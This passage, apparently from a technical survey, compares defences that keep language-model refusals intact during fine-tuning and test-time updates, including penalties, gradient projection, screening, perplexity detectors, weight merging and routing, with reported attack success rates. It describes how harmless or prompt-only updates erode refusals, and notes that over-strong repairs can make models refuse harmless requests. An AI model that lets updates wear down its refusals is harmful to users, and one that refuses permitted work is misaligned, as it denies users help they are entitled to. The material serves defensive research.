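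Both penalties are smallest at $\theta_0$, which is where the update starts. A smooth function has zero gradient at its minimum, so neither penalty affects the first step. Take a model with one weight that starts at 0, a task loss of $-\theta$ and a learning rate of 0.1. With a distance penalty, each step is

$$\theta_{s+1} = \theta_s - 0.1\,(-1 + \lambda\theta_s).$$

| Step | No penalty | $\lambda = 5$ | $\lambda = 20$ |
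|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.175 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.1998 | 0 |

The penalty makes a large difference by the tenth step. But the first step is the same in every column, so if refusals failed at 0.08, no value of $\lambda$ would prevent that. A very strong penalty only makes the weight oscillate between 0 and 0.1. The KL penalty has the same problem, because near $\theta_0$ it is roughly a squared distance weighted by the Fisher matrix.

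This follows from the mathematics, but it assumes that the update starts at the point the penalty pulls towards. If the operator keeps updates between queries and still measures distance from the original aligned model, the penalty acts from the first step of the second query. A penalty that pulls towards a different, safer model would also act immediately.

The experimental evidence on distance penalties is hard to interpret. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, tested Lisa, a method that alternates between training on safety examples and training on the task while penalising movement of the weights. For Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on GSM8K maths problems, the attack success rate (ASR) was 10.0% with Lisa and 20.8% with standard fine-tuning, but maths accuracy was 14.4% with Lisa and 41.2% with standard fine-tuning. For Qwen2.5-7B,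 Lisa had a slightly higher ASR (4.2% compared with 3.6%) and better accuracy. The Lisa runs used LoRA while the standard runs used full fine-tuning, and Lisa also trains on refusals, so these results don't isolate the effect of the penalty.

### Restraining the first words of a reply

Qi, Panda and colleagues designed an objective that limits changes to the openings of replies, where they think safety training has most of its effect. For a training reply $y$ to a prompt $x$, the loss is

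$$-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Its gradient is the ordinary next-token gradient with each token's contribution multiplied by a weight:

$$w_t = 2\sigma\!\left(-\beta_t \log \frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

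The weight shrinks as a token becomes more probable than it was in the aligned model. $\beta_t$ is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 after that. Suppose training has raised a token's probability from 1% to 10%. With $\beta_t = 2$, the weight is about 0.02, so the token hardly affects further training. With $\beta_t = 0.1$, the weight is still 0.89. The method needs the aligned model's probabilities for the training replies, but no safety examples.

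When training starts, the two models are identical and every $w_t$ equals 1, so the first step is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. Qi, Panda and colleagues recognised that early steps could break the model's alignment before the constraint took hold, so they raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. Llama-2-7B-Chat had an ASR of 1.5% before training. The table shows its ASR after training, in percent, with and without this warm-up.

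| Training task | Standard | Standard, warm-up | Constrained | Constrained, warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat summaries | 23.4 | 3.8 | 23.1 | 3.2 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| GSM8K maths | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

For the summaries, the constraint did almost nothing without a warm-up. It worked without one for the database queries, so early damage doesn't always make it ineffective. When standard training also had a warm-up, the constraint added little, and it lowered maths accuracy from 41.6% to 37.4%. Qi, Panda and colleagues credit the constraint with most of the improvement in safety, which is true of their runs on openly harmful data but not of these harmless tasks.

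A ten-step warm-up would fill an entire ten-step test-time update, and in a one-step update it would amount to a lower learning rate. If the update trains only on the prompt, this objective has nothing to protect, because the training text contains no reply.

### Averaging the weights

Kim and colleagues' 2025 paper on training settings also proposes averaging the weights during fine-tuning. The program keeps a running average, starting from $\bar\theta_0 = \theta_0$:

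$$\bar\theta_s = \eta\,\bar\theta_{s-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_s$$

If the model uses the averaged weights to generate its answer, averaging affects even a one-step update. With $\eta = 0.9$, the average moves only a tenth as far as the ordinary weights. After ten equal steps in the same direction, it has moved about 41% as far. Averaging requires storing one extra copy of the trainable weights, but no extra passes through the network.

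For such short updates, averaging the weights may protect refusals mainly by making the step smaller. Block and Zhang (2025) explain in *EMA Without the Lag* that averaging reduces erratic swings in training but slows learning, because old weights hold the average back. They propose a correction that removes this lag. This is useful for ordinary training, but in a short update the lag could be what protects refusals. A fair test would compare averaging with a lower learning rate, with both set to produce the same improvement on the task.

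### Mixing refusals into the training data

An operator can also add examples of harmful requests with refusals, $D_{\text{safe}}$, to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta; D) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}(\theta; D_{\text{safe}})$$

The added examples usually have some effect from the first step, because the aligned model rarely gives a refusal a probability of exactly 1. In the earlier one-weight model that refuses with probability $p$, the gradient of the refusal loss has size $1-p$, which is 0.4 for a request that the model refuses 60% of the time and 0.01 for one that it refuses 99% of the time. The added examples therefore produce the largest gradients on requests that the model only just refuses, which are probably also the ones most at risk.

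Adam can cancel this effect in the first step, because that step moves nearly every weight by the full learning rate and the gradient sets only the direction of each move. A small safety gradient changes a weight's move only if it is larger than an opposing task gradient. An operator may therefore need a large $\lambda$, or refusals to which the model assigns lower probability.

Adding safety examples to the training data has worked well in several fine-tuning experiments. In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a Llama 2 model on 100 harmful requests after fine-tuning. When safety examples made up 2.5% of the data, the attack success rate fell from 52% to 0% after fine-tuning on Dolly, from 32% to 4% on Alpaca and from 11% to 0% on GSM8K. Maths accuracy fell only from 37.1% to 36.3%, and the helpfulness score on Dolly fell from 2.07 to 1.94.

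Kim, Won and colleagues got less consistent results with more safety examples, equal to 10% of the task data. The ASR fell from 20.8% to 13.6% in Llama-2-7B-Chat, but rose from 3.6% to 6.7% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 5.4% to 8.5% in Gemma 2 9B. These rises are small and come from runs with a single random seed, so they may be due to chance, but they are still a reason to test the protection on each model.

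In fine-tuning, a few extra examples hardly change the amount of computation. In an update on one prompt, adding a single refusal of similar length would roughly double the computation per step, and the refusal would be half of the training text. Such a large share could teach the model to refuse too much, so the operator would also need to test the updated model on harmless requests.

### Removing the conflicting part of the gradient

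*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* describes SafeGrad, a method that changes the task gradient only when it conflicts with safety. Let $g$ be the task gradient and $a$ the gradient of the safety loss. If $g \cdot a < 0$, a step that improves the task makes the safety loss worse. The method then removes the conflicting component:

$$g' = g - \frac{g \cdot a}{\|a\|^2}\,a$$

It then trains on $g' + \rho a$, where $\rho$ sets how strongly each step also improves safety. If there is no conflict, $g'$ equals $g$.

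Suppose the task gradient is $g = (4, 0)$ and the safety gradient is $a = (-2, 1)$. A plain gradient step with learning rate $\alpha$ raises the safety loss by about $8\alpha$. Projection changes the task gradient to $g' = (0.8, 1.6)$, which is perpendicular to $a$, so the step leaves the safety loss unchanged to a first approximation. However, it lowers the task loss only a fifth as much as the plain step. Projection can remove a conflict even when the safety gradient is tiny, because the formula depends on the direction of $a$, not its size. But the choice of safety examples can easily distort a tiny gradient.

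Projection can work from the first step, provided $a$ comes from refusal examples. If $a$ came from a KL penalty towards the starting model, it would be zero at that step and there would be nothing to project. Adam also causes a problem, because its first step would rescale both components of $(0.8, 1.6)$ to the same size and move along $(1, 1)$, which raises the safety loss by about $\alpha$. The operator would need to apply the projection to the step that Adam produces.

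The extra cost is a safety gradient for each step, which roughly doubles the work if the safety and task batches are equally large.

#### Does the path curve back?

Springer and colleagues argue that projection protects a model only temporarily. In their theory, training that starts at right angles to the sensitive directions still bends into them, which produces the fourth-power growth in damage. They conclude that methods based on the first gradient give false reassurance unless they track the sensitive directions throughout training.

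However, their proof concerns ordinary gradient descent that happens to start in a safe direction, so it doesn't quite cover projection. If a program removes all movement along a fixed set of directions at every step, the weights never move along them, whatever the curvature of the task loss. The stronger part of the objection is that the sensitive directions can still rotate as the other weights change. SafeGrad may follow some of that rotation if it recomputes $a$ at each step. The main experiments of Springer and colleagues don't include a projection defence, so they don't show how quickly one would fail.

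A short update may also end before the bend matters. Let $\kappa$ measure how quickly the task gradient changes along the path. From the formula for plain gradient descent in the previous section, the bend after $S$ steps, relative to the straight-line movement, is about

$$\frac{(S-1)\,\alpha\kappa}{2}.$$

If $\alpha\kappa = 0.1$, the ratio is zero after one step, 5% after two and 45% after ten. One or two steps might therefore avoid the problem, while ten might not. This is an inference from the formula, and 0.1 is only an illustrative value. Researchers would have to measure $\kappa$ in real test-time updates.

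A more immediate weakness is that SafeGrad finds no conflict to remove when the average safety gradient is zero, though a large step could still do damage. Springer and colleagues assume that the aligned model is already at such a point, where its safety behavior is best. In the earlier two-weight example of the Fisher matrix, moving 0.1 along the sharp direction caused a KL divergence of 0.5, even though the divergence had zero gradient at the start. To prevent this, the operator would have to block movement along the sharp directions, which requires more than one average gradient.

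### Probing for safer steps

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing*, found gradient conflict when they trained Llama 2 on Alpaca. The direction that improved the task had a cosine similarity above 0.3 with a harmful direction in many layers. (A value of 1 would mean that the two directions were the same, and 0 that they were at right angles.) They define the harmful direction using a safety loss that contrasts refusals with harmful answers to the same requests:

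$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}(\theta; D_{\text{refusals}}) - \mathcal{L}(\theta; D_{\text{harmful answers}})$$

Their method, safety-aware probing, adds small temporary changes $V$ to the activations in layers 11 to 20 of the network. Each training step works as follows:

1. The program calculates a small harmful change in the weights, $\Delta = \epsilon\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$. It does not apply this change to the model.
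2. It measures how the change would affect the task loss, using $\mathcal{L}(\theta + \Delta, V; D) - \mathcal{L}(\theta, V; D)$.
3. It chooses $V$ to increase this difference, so that the harmful change would make the task loss worse.
4. It takes an ordinary gradient step on the task with $V$ in place, and starts the next step with $V = 0$.

This can affect the first step because the aligned model gives the harmful answers low probability, so their loss usually has a substantial gradient even when the model is almost certain to refuse.

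Wu and colleagues trained three models of about seven billion parameters each on 2,000 Alpaca examples. The table shows the average share of harmful replies to 1,000 requests and a score for how closely ordinary replies matched reference answers. The step times come from a slightly different set of models.

| Training | Harmful replies (%) | Reply score | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 0.456 | – |
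| Standard | 37.4 | 0.516 | 0.50 |
| Lisa | 25.9 | 0.501 | 0.55 |
| Safety examples mixed in | 26.2 | 0.511 | 0.54 |
| Safety-aware probing | 23.1 | 0.519 | 1.28 |

Probing gave the best safety result with no loss on the task. But it left the models much safer than they were before training, so it did more than preserve their existing refusals. Almost a third of their replies were harmful to begin with, and standard training raised that share by only five percentage points. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether probing can protect a chat model that refuses nearly all harmful requests.

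The method hardly increases memory use, but each step takes about 2.5 times as long. Wu and colleagues found that probing for 5 epochs beat the other methods at 15, so it can make up the lost time in a long run by training for fewer epochs, but not in a one-step update.

### Changing the coordinates before freezing

Freezing the weights that matter most for refusals may not protect refusals, because the information may be spread over many weights. Suppose refusals depend on the sum of two weights, $w_1 + w_2$. Freezing $w_1$ alone doesn't help, because changing $w_2$ still changes the sum. Rewriting the two weights as their sum and their difference makes it possible to freeze the sum and train the difference.

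WSR-Tune, the method that Kim, Won and colleagues propose, applies this idea to the matrices of a language model. The program runs the model on harmful requests paired with refusals and collects the inputs to each matrix $W$ as the columns of another matrix, $H$. It then finds the main directions of those inputs and rewrites $W$ in the new coordinates:

$$HH^\top = U\Sigma U^\top, \qquad \widetilde W = WU$$

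The columns of $U$ are the new directions, and $\Sigma$ shows how strongly the inputs vary along each. Since $W = \widetilde W U^\top$, rewriting the weights this way doesn't change the model's output. The program ranks the entries of $\widetilde W$ by the size of their gradients on safety examples, freezes the top 10% and trains the rest.

The next table compares full fine-tuning with WSR-Tune on maths problems. The ASR is an average over harmful requests worded plainly and in three ways designed to get past refusals. All values are percentages.

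| Model | ASR, standard | ASR, WSR-Tune | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, WSR-Tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 20.8 | 6.9 | 41.2 | 39.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 10.0 | 1.4 | 45.9 | 49.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.7 | 6.4 | 21.5 | 22.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.3 | 5.6 | 12.1 | 13.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.6 | 2.7 | 67.3 | 70.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.4 | 5.0 | 69.8 | 70.8 |

The improvement is large for the two Llama 2 models and modest for the newer ones. It is unclear how much of it comes from the new coordinates. In Llama-2-7B, freezing the most important weights in the original coordinates lowered the ASR to 9.2% with slightly better accuracy (40.4%), so most of the benefit did not require changing coordinates.

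WSR-Tune had nearly the same ASR with 1% of the entries frozen (6.8%) as with 10% frozen (6.9%). The change of coordinates may itself affect training, even when few entries are frozen, because Adam rescales each coordinate separately. A run in the new coordinates with no frozen entries would test this.

Frozen entries can't change at any step, including the first. Finding the coordinates for Llama-2-7B took nine and a half minutes on one B200 chip, far too long to repeat for every query. But if the operator resets the model after each reply, every update starts from the same weights and can reuse the same coordinates and frozen entries.

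The LoRA version would suit test-time training better, but its benefits were smaller. Compared with ordinary LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the attack success rate from 5.8% to 4.2%, but it also reduced accuracy from 25.3% to 24.0%.

### Hardening the model before any query

LoX, the method of Perin and colleagues, changes the model once, before anyone updates it. It requires both the aligned weights and the weights from before safety training. Let $\Delta W$ be the change that safety training made to a matrix, and let $P_k$ keep only the part of that change in its $k$ strongest directions. The hardened matrix is

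$$W_{\text{LoX}} = W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W + c\,P_k\Delta W.$$

In the main experiment, Perin and colleagues used $k = 6$ and $c = 1.25$, which makes the strongest part of the safety change 2.25 times as large. They chose $k$ as the smallest number of directions that could reproduce the aligned model's safety. Enlarging the change takes some matrix calculations but no training, and it adds no computation when the model answers a query.

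Perin and colleagues aligned a Llama 2 model with 65,600 preference examples. Hardening it lowered the attack success rate (ASR) after fine-tuning from 52% to 7% for Dolly, from 32% to 9% for Alpaca and from 11% to 0% for GSM8K. Maths accuracy fell by 0.6 points, and helpfulness on Dolly rose slightly. They explain the effect with maps of ASR around the model's weights, which show the ordinary aligned model in a narrow safe region and the hardened model in a wider one. The same weight change was therefore less likely to move the hardened model out of its safe region.

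The protection was weaker in other models. In a Llama 2 model aligned with only 22,500 examples, hardening lowered the ASR after Alpaca training from 69% to only 56%. In two versions of Mistral 7B, it lowered the ASR by three points on the same data. Hardening also failed to help Llama 2 when the model was trained on GSM8K at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$. Pushing the weights too far made models write nonsense, so one of the Mistral models needed a smaller $c$.

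Hardening might work better for test-time updates than for fine-tuning, because a short update usually moves the weights less and is less likely to take them out of the safe area. This is a guess based on the maps, and a single step at a high learning rate could still move the weights out of that area. An operator also can't use LoX unless the developer has released the weights from before safety training.

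### Using these protections at test time

All of these experiments tested protections in ordinary fine-tuning, so they don't show how well those protections would work in an update on a single query. Some test-time methods include a KL penalty, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues apply theirs only to attempts at the current problem, and Khattar and colleagues, who did measure harmful replies, used no penalty. Neither study shows whether a penalty computed on harmful requests would preserve refusals.

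Projection could take less compute at test time than in fine-tuning if the operator resets the model after every reply. The safety gradient at $\theta_0$ is then the same for every query, so the operator can compute it once and store it. Adding projection to a one-step update would require only an extra dot product and subtraction. With LoRA, the added matrices would also have to start from the same values each time for the stored gradient to be reusable. Steps after the first would need a new safety gradient, because by then the weights depend on the query.

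The prompt-only experiment of Antonelli and colleagues would be a good place to test these protections, since one LoRA step raised the ASR@10 of Qwen2.5 7B from 2% to 38%. Researchers could repeat that step separately with a KL penalty, projection, added refusals, frozen coordinates and a lower learning rate, and compare the results at the same improvement on a useful task. The zero-gradient argument implies that with an exact KL penalty towards the starting model, the ASR@10 should stay at about 38%, however strong the penalty.

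## Checks before and repairs after the update

An operator who rents a fine-tuning service may not be able to change the loss or the gradients. The operator can still screen the training text before the update, test or repair the model afterwards, or keep risky requests away from the updated weights.

### Screening the training text

The simplest check is to run the training text through a content filter and skip the update if the filter flags anything. This should stop most prompt-only updates on harmful requests. It does little about harmless text that weakens refusals, because that text contains nothing for the filter to flag. Zhang and colleagues, who developed DataShield, point out that standard filters such as Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service miss these examples.

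DataShield uses the model's internal activations instead. It takes harmful requests, each paired with a compliant answer and a refusal, and averages the difference in activations between the two responses. This average gives a compliance direction, and DataShield classifies a training example as risky if it shifts the activations far in that direction. Open-ended questions with long answers were the most likely to weaken refusals.

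Reddy and colleagues compute each example's gradient in only the last four blocks of the network, compress it to 64 numbers per layer, and measure how well it matches the gradients of unsafe replies. Scoring 939,343 examples took about an hour on eight H100 chips, or roughly 0.03 chip-seconds per example. At that rate, scoring 250 variants of a grid puzzle would take about eight seconds on one chip, compared with roughly seven minutes for the ARC update. The examples they removed included many arithmetic word problems, which may help explain why training on GSM8K weakened refusals in some experiments.

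Screening is harder to use on a single query, though. Reddy and colleagues rank a large collection and drop the worst fifth, but a prompt-only update has one text and nothing to rank it against. Variants of one puzzle would probably get similar scores, so the operator would have to accept or reject the whole set using a fixed threshold. But individual scores can be unreliable. In one test, Reddy and colleagues scored examples of insecure and secure code using two models that had become broadly misaligned after training on the insecure code. A random insecure example outscored a random secure one 87% of the time in a Mistral model but only 60% in a Qwen model (chance is 50%).

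### Withholding rewards

In TTRL, the model writes its training text during the update, so the operator can't screen all of it in advance. Khattar and colleagues tried filtering the rewards instead. If the majority answer is not a number, every reply gets a reward of 0, so the prompt produces no update.

In a simple case, where Khattar and colleagues mixed harmful requests into the maths problems for Qwen2.5 0.5B, the filter prevented both the loss of maths accuracy and the change in harmful replies. That change was an improvement, however, since the model's attack success rate (ASR) fell from 27% to 5% without the filter. The filter failed in harder cases, where they used prompts designed to exploit test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) itself.

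They did not test it on the mixture of maths and everyday instructions, where ASR rose by 2 to 16 points. It might work well there, because few replies to everyday requests end in a number. But it would also prevent the model from learning from questions without numerical answers.

### Comparing perplexity before and after

Antonelli and colleagues propose a test that needs only the old and new weights, not the training text. The operator keeps a private set of 100 harmful requests, each paired with the opening of a compliant answer. The program calculates the perplexity of each opening $t$ given its request $q$, written $\text{PPL}_\theta(t \mid q)$, which is the exponential of the average next-token loss on the opening.

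If the model gives each token a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. If an update raises those probabilities to 0.2, the perplexity drops to 5. The program calculates this drop for every pair and divides the average drop by its standard deviation:

$$D_i = \text{PPL}_\theta(t_i \mid q_i) - \text{PPL}_{\theta'}(t_i \mid q_i), \qquad d = \frac{\bar D}{s_D}.$$

The second formula is a version of Cohen's $d$, a common measure of effect size. A large positive $d$ means that compliant openings have fairly consistently become more probable. The program flags the update if $d$ exceeds a threshold set for that model.

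Antonelli and colleagues tested this on four models with five-step LoRA updates, using either harmful examples or harmless ones from Alpaca or MATH, a collection of competition problems. They set the detector's thresholds on half of the updates and tested it on the other half, which contained 49 harmful and 50 harmless updates per model. The detector caught every harmful update and flagged at most one harmless update per model (2%).

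The harmful updates used to test the detector were easy to detect. On AdvBench, after updates of this kind, all four models gave at least one harmful answer out of ten replies to 94% or more of the requests. Antonelli and colleagues did not test the detector on prompt-only updates, which did much less damage. A prompt-only update might also make the model comply with the request it was trained on while hardly changing its perplexity on the private set.

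The check takes little compute. Antonelli and colleagues say it needs two extra forward passes over the 100 harmful pairs and a comparison set of 100 maths questions. An operator who always starts from the same weights can store and reuse the results of the first pass, and the threshold applies only to the harmful pairs, so one pass over those 100 short texts per update would be enough.

#### The harmless updates

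The Alpaca and MATH runs are among the few published test-time updates on strictly harmless text. By this measure, they rarely raised the probability of compliant openings as much as the harmful updates did. This is mildly reassuring, but the thresholds were loose enough that an update with a $d$ of 0.5 would pass in every model. They were 0.56 for Llama3 8B, 0.66 for Gemma 7B, 0.77 for Qwen3 8B and 0.91 for Qwen2.5 1.5B. If the changes followed a normal curve, a $d$ of 0.5 would mean that perplexity had dropped on about 69% of the pairs.

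Uneven changes can also make a shift look small. Suppose an update lowers perplexity by 1 on 90 pairs and by 400 on the other 10. Every compliant opening has become more probable, but $d$ is only 0.34 because the average drop is 40.9 and the standard deviation is about 120.

Perplexity does not measure compliance, so the harmless runs can't show whether the model still refuses harmful requests. The opening of a compliant reply can become many times more probable and still be too unlikely for the model ever to use. But if the model only just refuses a request, a small shift may be enough to change its reply.

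### Repairing the weights

Once an update has weakened refusals, the operator can try to restore them. A little further training on refusals can be enough, as the recovery with ten safety examples showed. Merging weights requires no training at query time. The simplest version, task arithmetic, adds a fixed safety change to the updated weights:

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta' + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{safe}} - \theta)$$

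Here $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ is a copy of the original model with extra safety training, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the repair.

Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, present SafeTune, a software library that lets users run many repair methods through one interface. They first fine-tuned four models with LoRA for one pass through harmless data, producing 16 fine-tuned models, 15 of which refused fewer harmful requests than before. Training on maths data lowered the refusal rate by at most 5.6 percentage points, while training on the Dolly dataset lowered it by 26 to 44 points.

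In a separate case study, the same researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors and then tried three kinds of merging. The table shows refusal rates on two sets of harmful requests and accuracy on a medical exam, in percent.

| Model | HarmBench refusals | AdvBench refusals | Medical exam | Repair time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.0 | 96.0 | 52.5 | – |
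| After medical training | 57.5 | 81.5 | 50.6 | – |
| Task arithmetic | 72.0 | 86.5 | 50.0 | 2.9 |
| RESTA | 60.0 | 76.5 | 46.5 | 16.6 |
| SafeMerge | 72.0 | 92.0 | 53.1 | 4.3 |

The best repairs recovered about half of the lost HarmBench refusals. Repair strength matters a great deal. Task arithmetic worked with $\alpha = 0.2$, but in another run at full strength it reduced refusals to 13.5% and exam accuracy to 20.7%. Repairs can also raise refusals above their original rate. Llama-3.1-8B refused 80.3% of harmful requests before maths training, 77.5% after it and 96.7% after task arithmetic. The increase may be an improvement, but the repaired model may also refuse more harmless requests.

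In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) repaired the safety of VibeThinker-3B, a model extensively trained in reasoning. Their method makes 30 copies of the model with small random changes, has another model score the copies' replies, and moves the weights towards the better copies. It also pulls the weights back towards their starting point. The share of unsafe replies fell from 15.4% to 9.9% after training on only 30 prompts, half of them harmful. The instruction-tuned model from which VibeThinker was built scored 10.5%. Accuracy on 200 maths problems fell only slightly, from 93.0% to 92.5%. The study covered one model and one training run, and the model that scored the training replies also scored the test replies.

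#### Can an operator afford this for every query?

Task arithmetic could add almost no computation per query. The safety change is the same each time, so the operator can add it to the original weights once and apply every test-time update on top. Choosing the strength $\alpha$ is difficult because a single value might be too weak after one update and too strong after another. Seth and colleagues tuned it for their fine-tuned model, but an operator can't run a safety benchmark for every query to do the same.

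SafeMerge decides layer by layer how to blend the weights, so it would have to run after each update. Its four-second run adds little to a seven-minute ARC update, but it could take longer than a single update step on a short prompt. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) describes a repair that acts on a finished LoRA addition and needs no training data when the operator applies it. This would suit test-time training, which often produces a LoRA addition, but the method was developed for models specialised in a whole field.

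Latif and colleagues' method generated 90,000 replies over 300 rounds, which is far too slow to run for every query. It makes sense only for updates the operator intends to keep. Retraining on ten refusals is much faster, but it could still take as long as the update itself and undo some of what the model has just learned.

### Using the original weights for risky requests

If the operator still has the original weights, the updated model doesn't need to answer every request. A classifier can send requests that look harmful to the original model and all others to the updated one. Let $m$ be the share of harmful requests that the classifier misses, and let $a_0$ and $a_1$ be the ASRs of the original and updated models. If a missed request is no more likely than any other to get a harmful reply, the combined rate is

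$$\text{ASR} = (1-m)\,a_0 + m\,a_1.$$

For Qwen2.5 7B, one prompt-only LoRA step raised the attack success rate from 0.8% to 17.8%. A classifier that missed 5% of harmful requests would lower it to about 1.7%. The rate might be higher than that, because a request that gets past the classifier may also get past the model's safety training.

The classifier should not depend on the updated model's activations. *SaLoRA* (2025) reports that simple classifiers trained on the activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat lost more than ten points of accuracy after LoRA fine-tuning. The boundary between harmful and harmless requests may have moved, which would be consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that the two remain separable after fine-tuning. *HyperSafe* (2026) addresses this by building a small side network for each fine-tuned model from its activations on calibration prompts. In test-time training,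 every update produces a new model, so the operator would have to repeat this setup for each query unless the classifier read the original model's activations instead.

In *CLEAR* (2026), a gate scores the risk of each prompt and uses the score to scale a LoRA addition trained on safe replies. An operator could use a similar score to shrink the test-time update on risky prompts instead of skipping it entirely, although nobody appears to have tried this.

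Switching models partway through a reply is harder. A language model stores intermediate results for the text it has already processed, and results from one set of weights generally don't fit another, so the original model would have to process the whole conversation again. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) avoids this reprocessing with specially designed LoRA additions that can take over mid-reply. Its router, which detects harmful replies, has an F1 score above 80% across six kinds of harm. F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of harmful replies caught, so if both were 80%, the router would miss one harmful reply in five.

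### Filters and changes to the prompt

An operator can also put filters around the model, because updating the model's weights doesn't change the filters. In *Safety Context Injection* (2026), a separate system refuses clearly dangerous requests and passes the others on with added safety information. This information helps only if the updated model still responds to it. A filter on replies can catch harm that was not obvious from the request. Llama Guard 3, which Khattar and colleagues used as their judge, is such a filter, so it could have blocked every reply they counted as harmful.

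General filters can miss harm that is specific to one field. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on prompts designed to test fair lending, the share of replies that used attributes such as sex or religion to justify a decision rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. A filter built to spot weapons instructions or malware would probably let those replies through.

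Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, change neither the weights nor the words of the prompt. A language model first converts each token into a vector, and their method adjusts these vectors until the reply gets a low harm score from OpenAI's moderation service. Let $X$ be the prompt's vectors and $\Phi(X)$ the score of the resulting reply. The program adds random noise $U_i$ to the vectors several times, generates a new reply each time and estimates which direction raises the score:

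$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Phi(X+\mu U_i)-\Phi(X)}{\mu}\,U_i$$

The number $\mu$ controls the amount of noise. The program then moves $X$ a small distance in the opposite direction and repeats until the score is below 0.1 or it has taken ten steps.

On 2,000 harmful requests worded to get past refusals, flagged replies from Llama 3.1 8B fell from 218 to 0. Three other models also ended with none, while Gemma 3 1B went from 278 to 59. These results are less impressive than they look because Saglam and Kalogerias measured success with the same moderation service that guided the adjustments. The process took about 8 to 29 seconds for each prompt that needed it. An operator with access to the moderation score could withhold the reply immediately, so the only benefit of the extra time is that the user gets a harmless answer when the reply would otherwise be blocked.

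Saglam and Kalogerias did not test the method on updated weights, where it could work less well. They describe it as amplifying a model's existing safety training rather than fully replacing it, and suggest that Gemma's thin safety training may explain its weaker result. A test-time update that damages refusals could weaken the method's effect in the same way.

### Comparing the options

| Protection | Added cost | What it can miss | Tested on test-time updates? |
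|---|---|---|---|
| Screening by gradients | About 0.03 chip-seconds per example | Risk in a single text with nothing to rank it against | No |
| Rewarding only numerical answers | Almost none | Harmful replies that end in a number | Yes, with mixed results |
| Perplexity detector | One or two passes over short texts | Small or uneven shifts | Yes, but not on prompt-only updates |
| Merging weights | From almost nothing to 17 seconds | About half of the lost refusals in the best medical repairs | No |
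| Retraining for safety | From a few steps to 90,000 replies | New refusals of harmless requests | No |
| Original weights for risky requests | One classifier check | Requests that look harmless | No |
| Separate filters | One or two checks by another model | Harm specific to one field | Only as judges in experiments |
| Adjusting the prompt's vectors | 8 to 29 seconds when needed | Failures in models with weak safety training | No |

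For an operator who resets the weights after each reply, sending requests that a classifier flags as risky to the original model looks like the best tradeoff. This needs no repair and no estimate of how much the update has weakened refusals. A filter on replies can catch some of what the classifier misses.

An operator who keeps updates can't return to the original weights without losing what the model has learned. Such an operator could run the perplexity test after every update and make slower repairs only when the test raises an alarm. The test should always compare the current model with the original aligned one, because a long series of small shifts could pass unnoticed if each model were compared only with the one before it.
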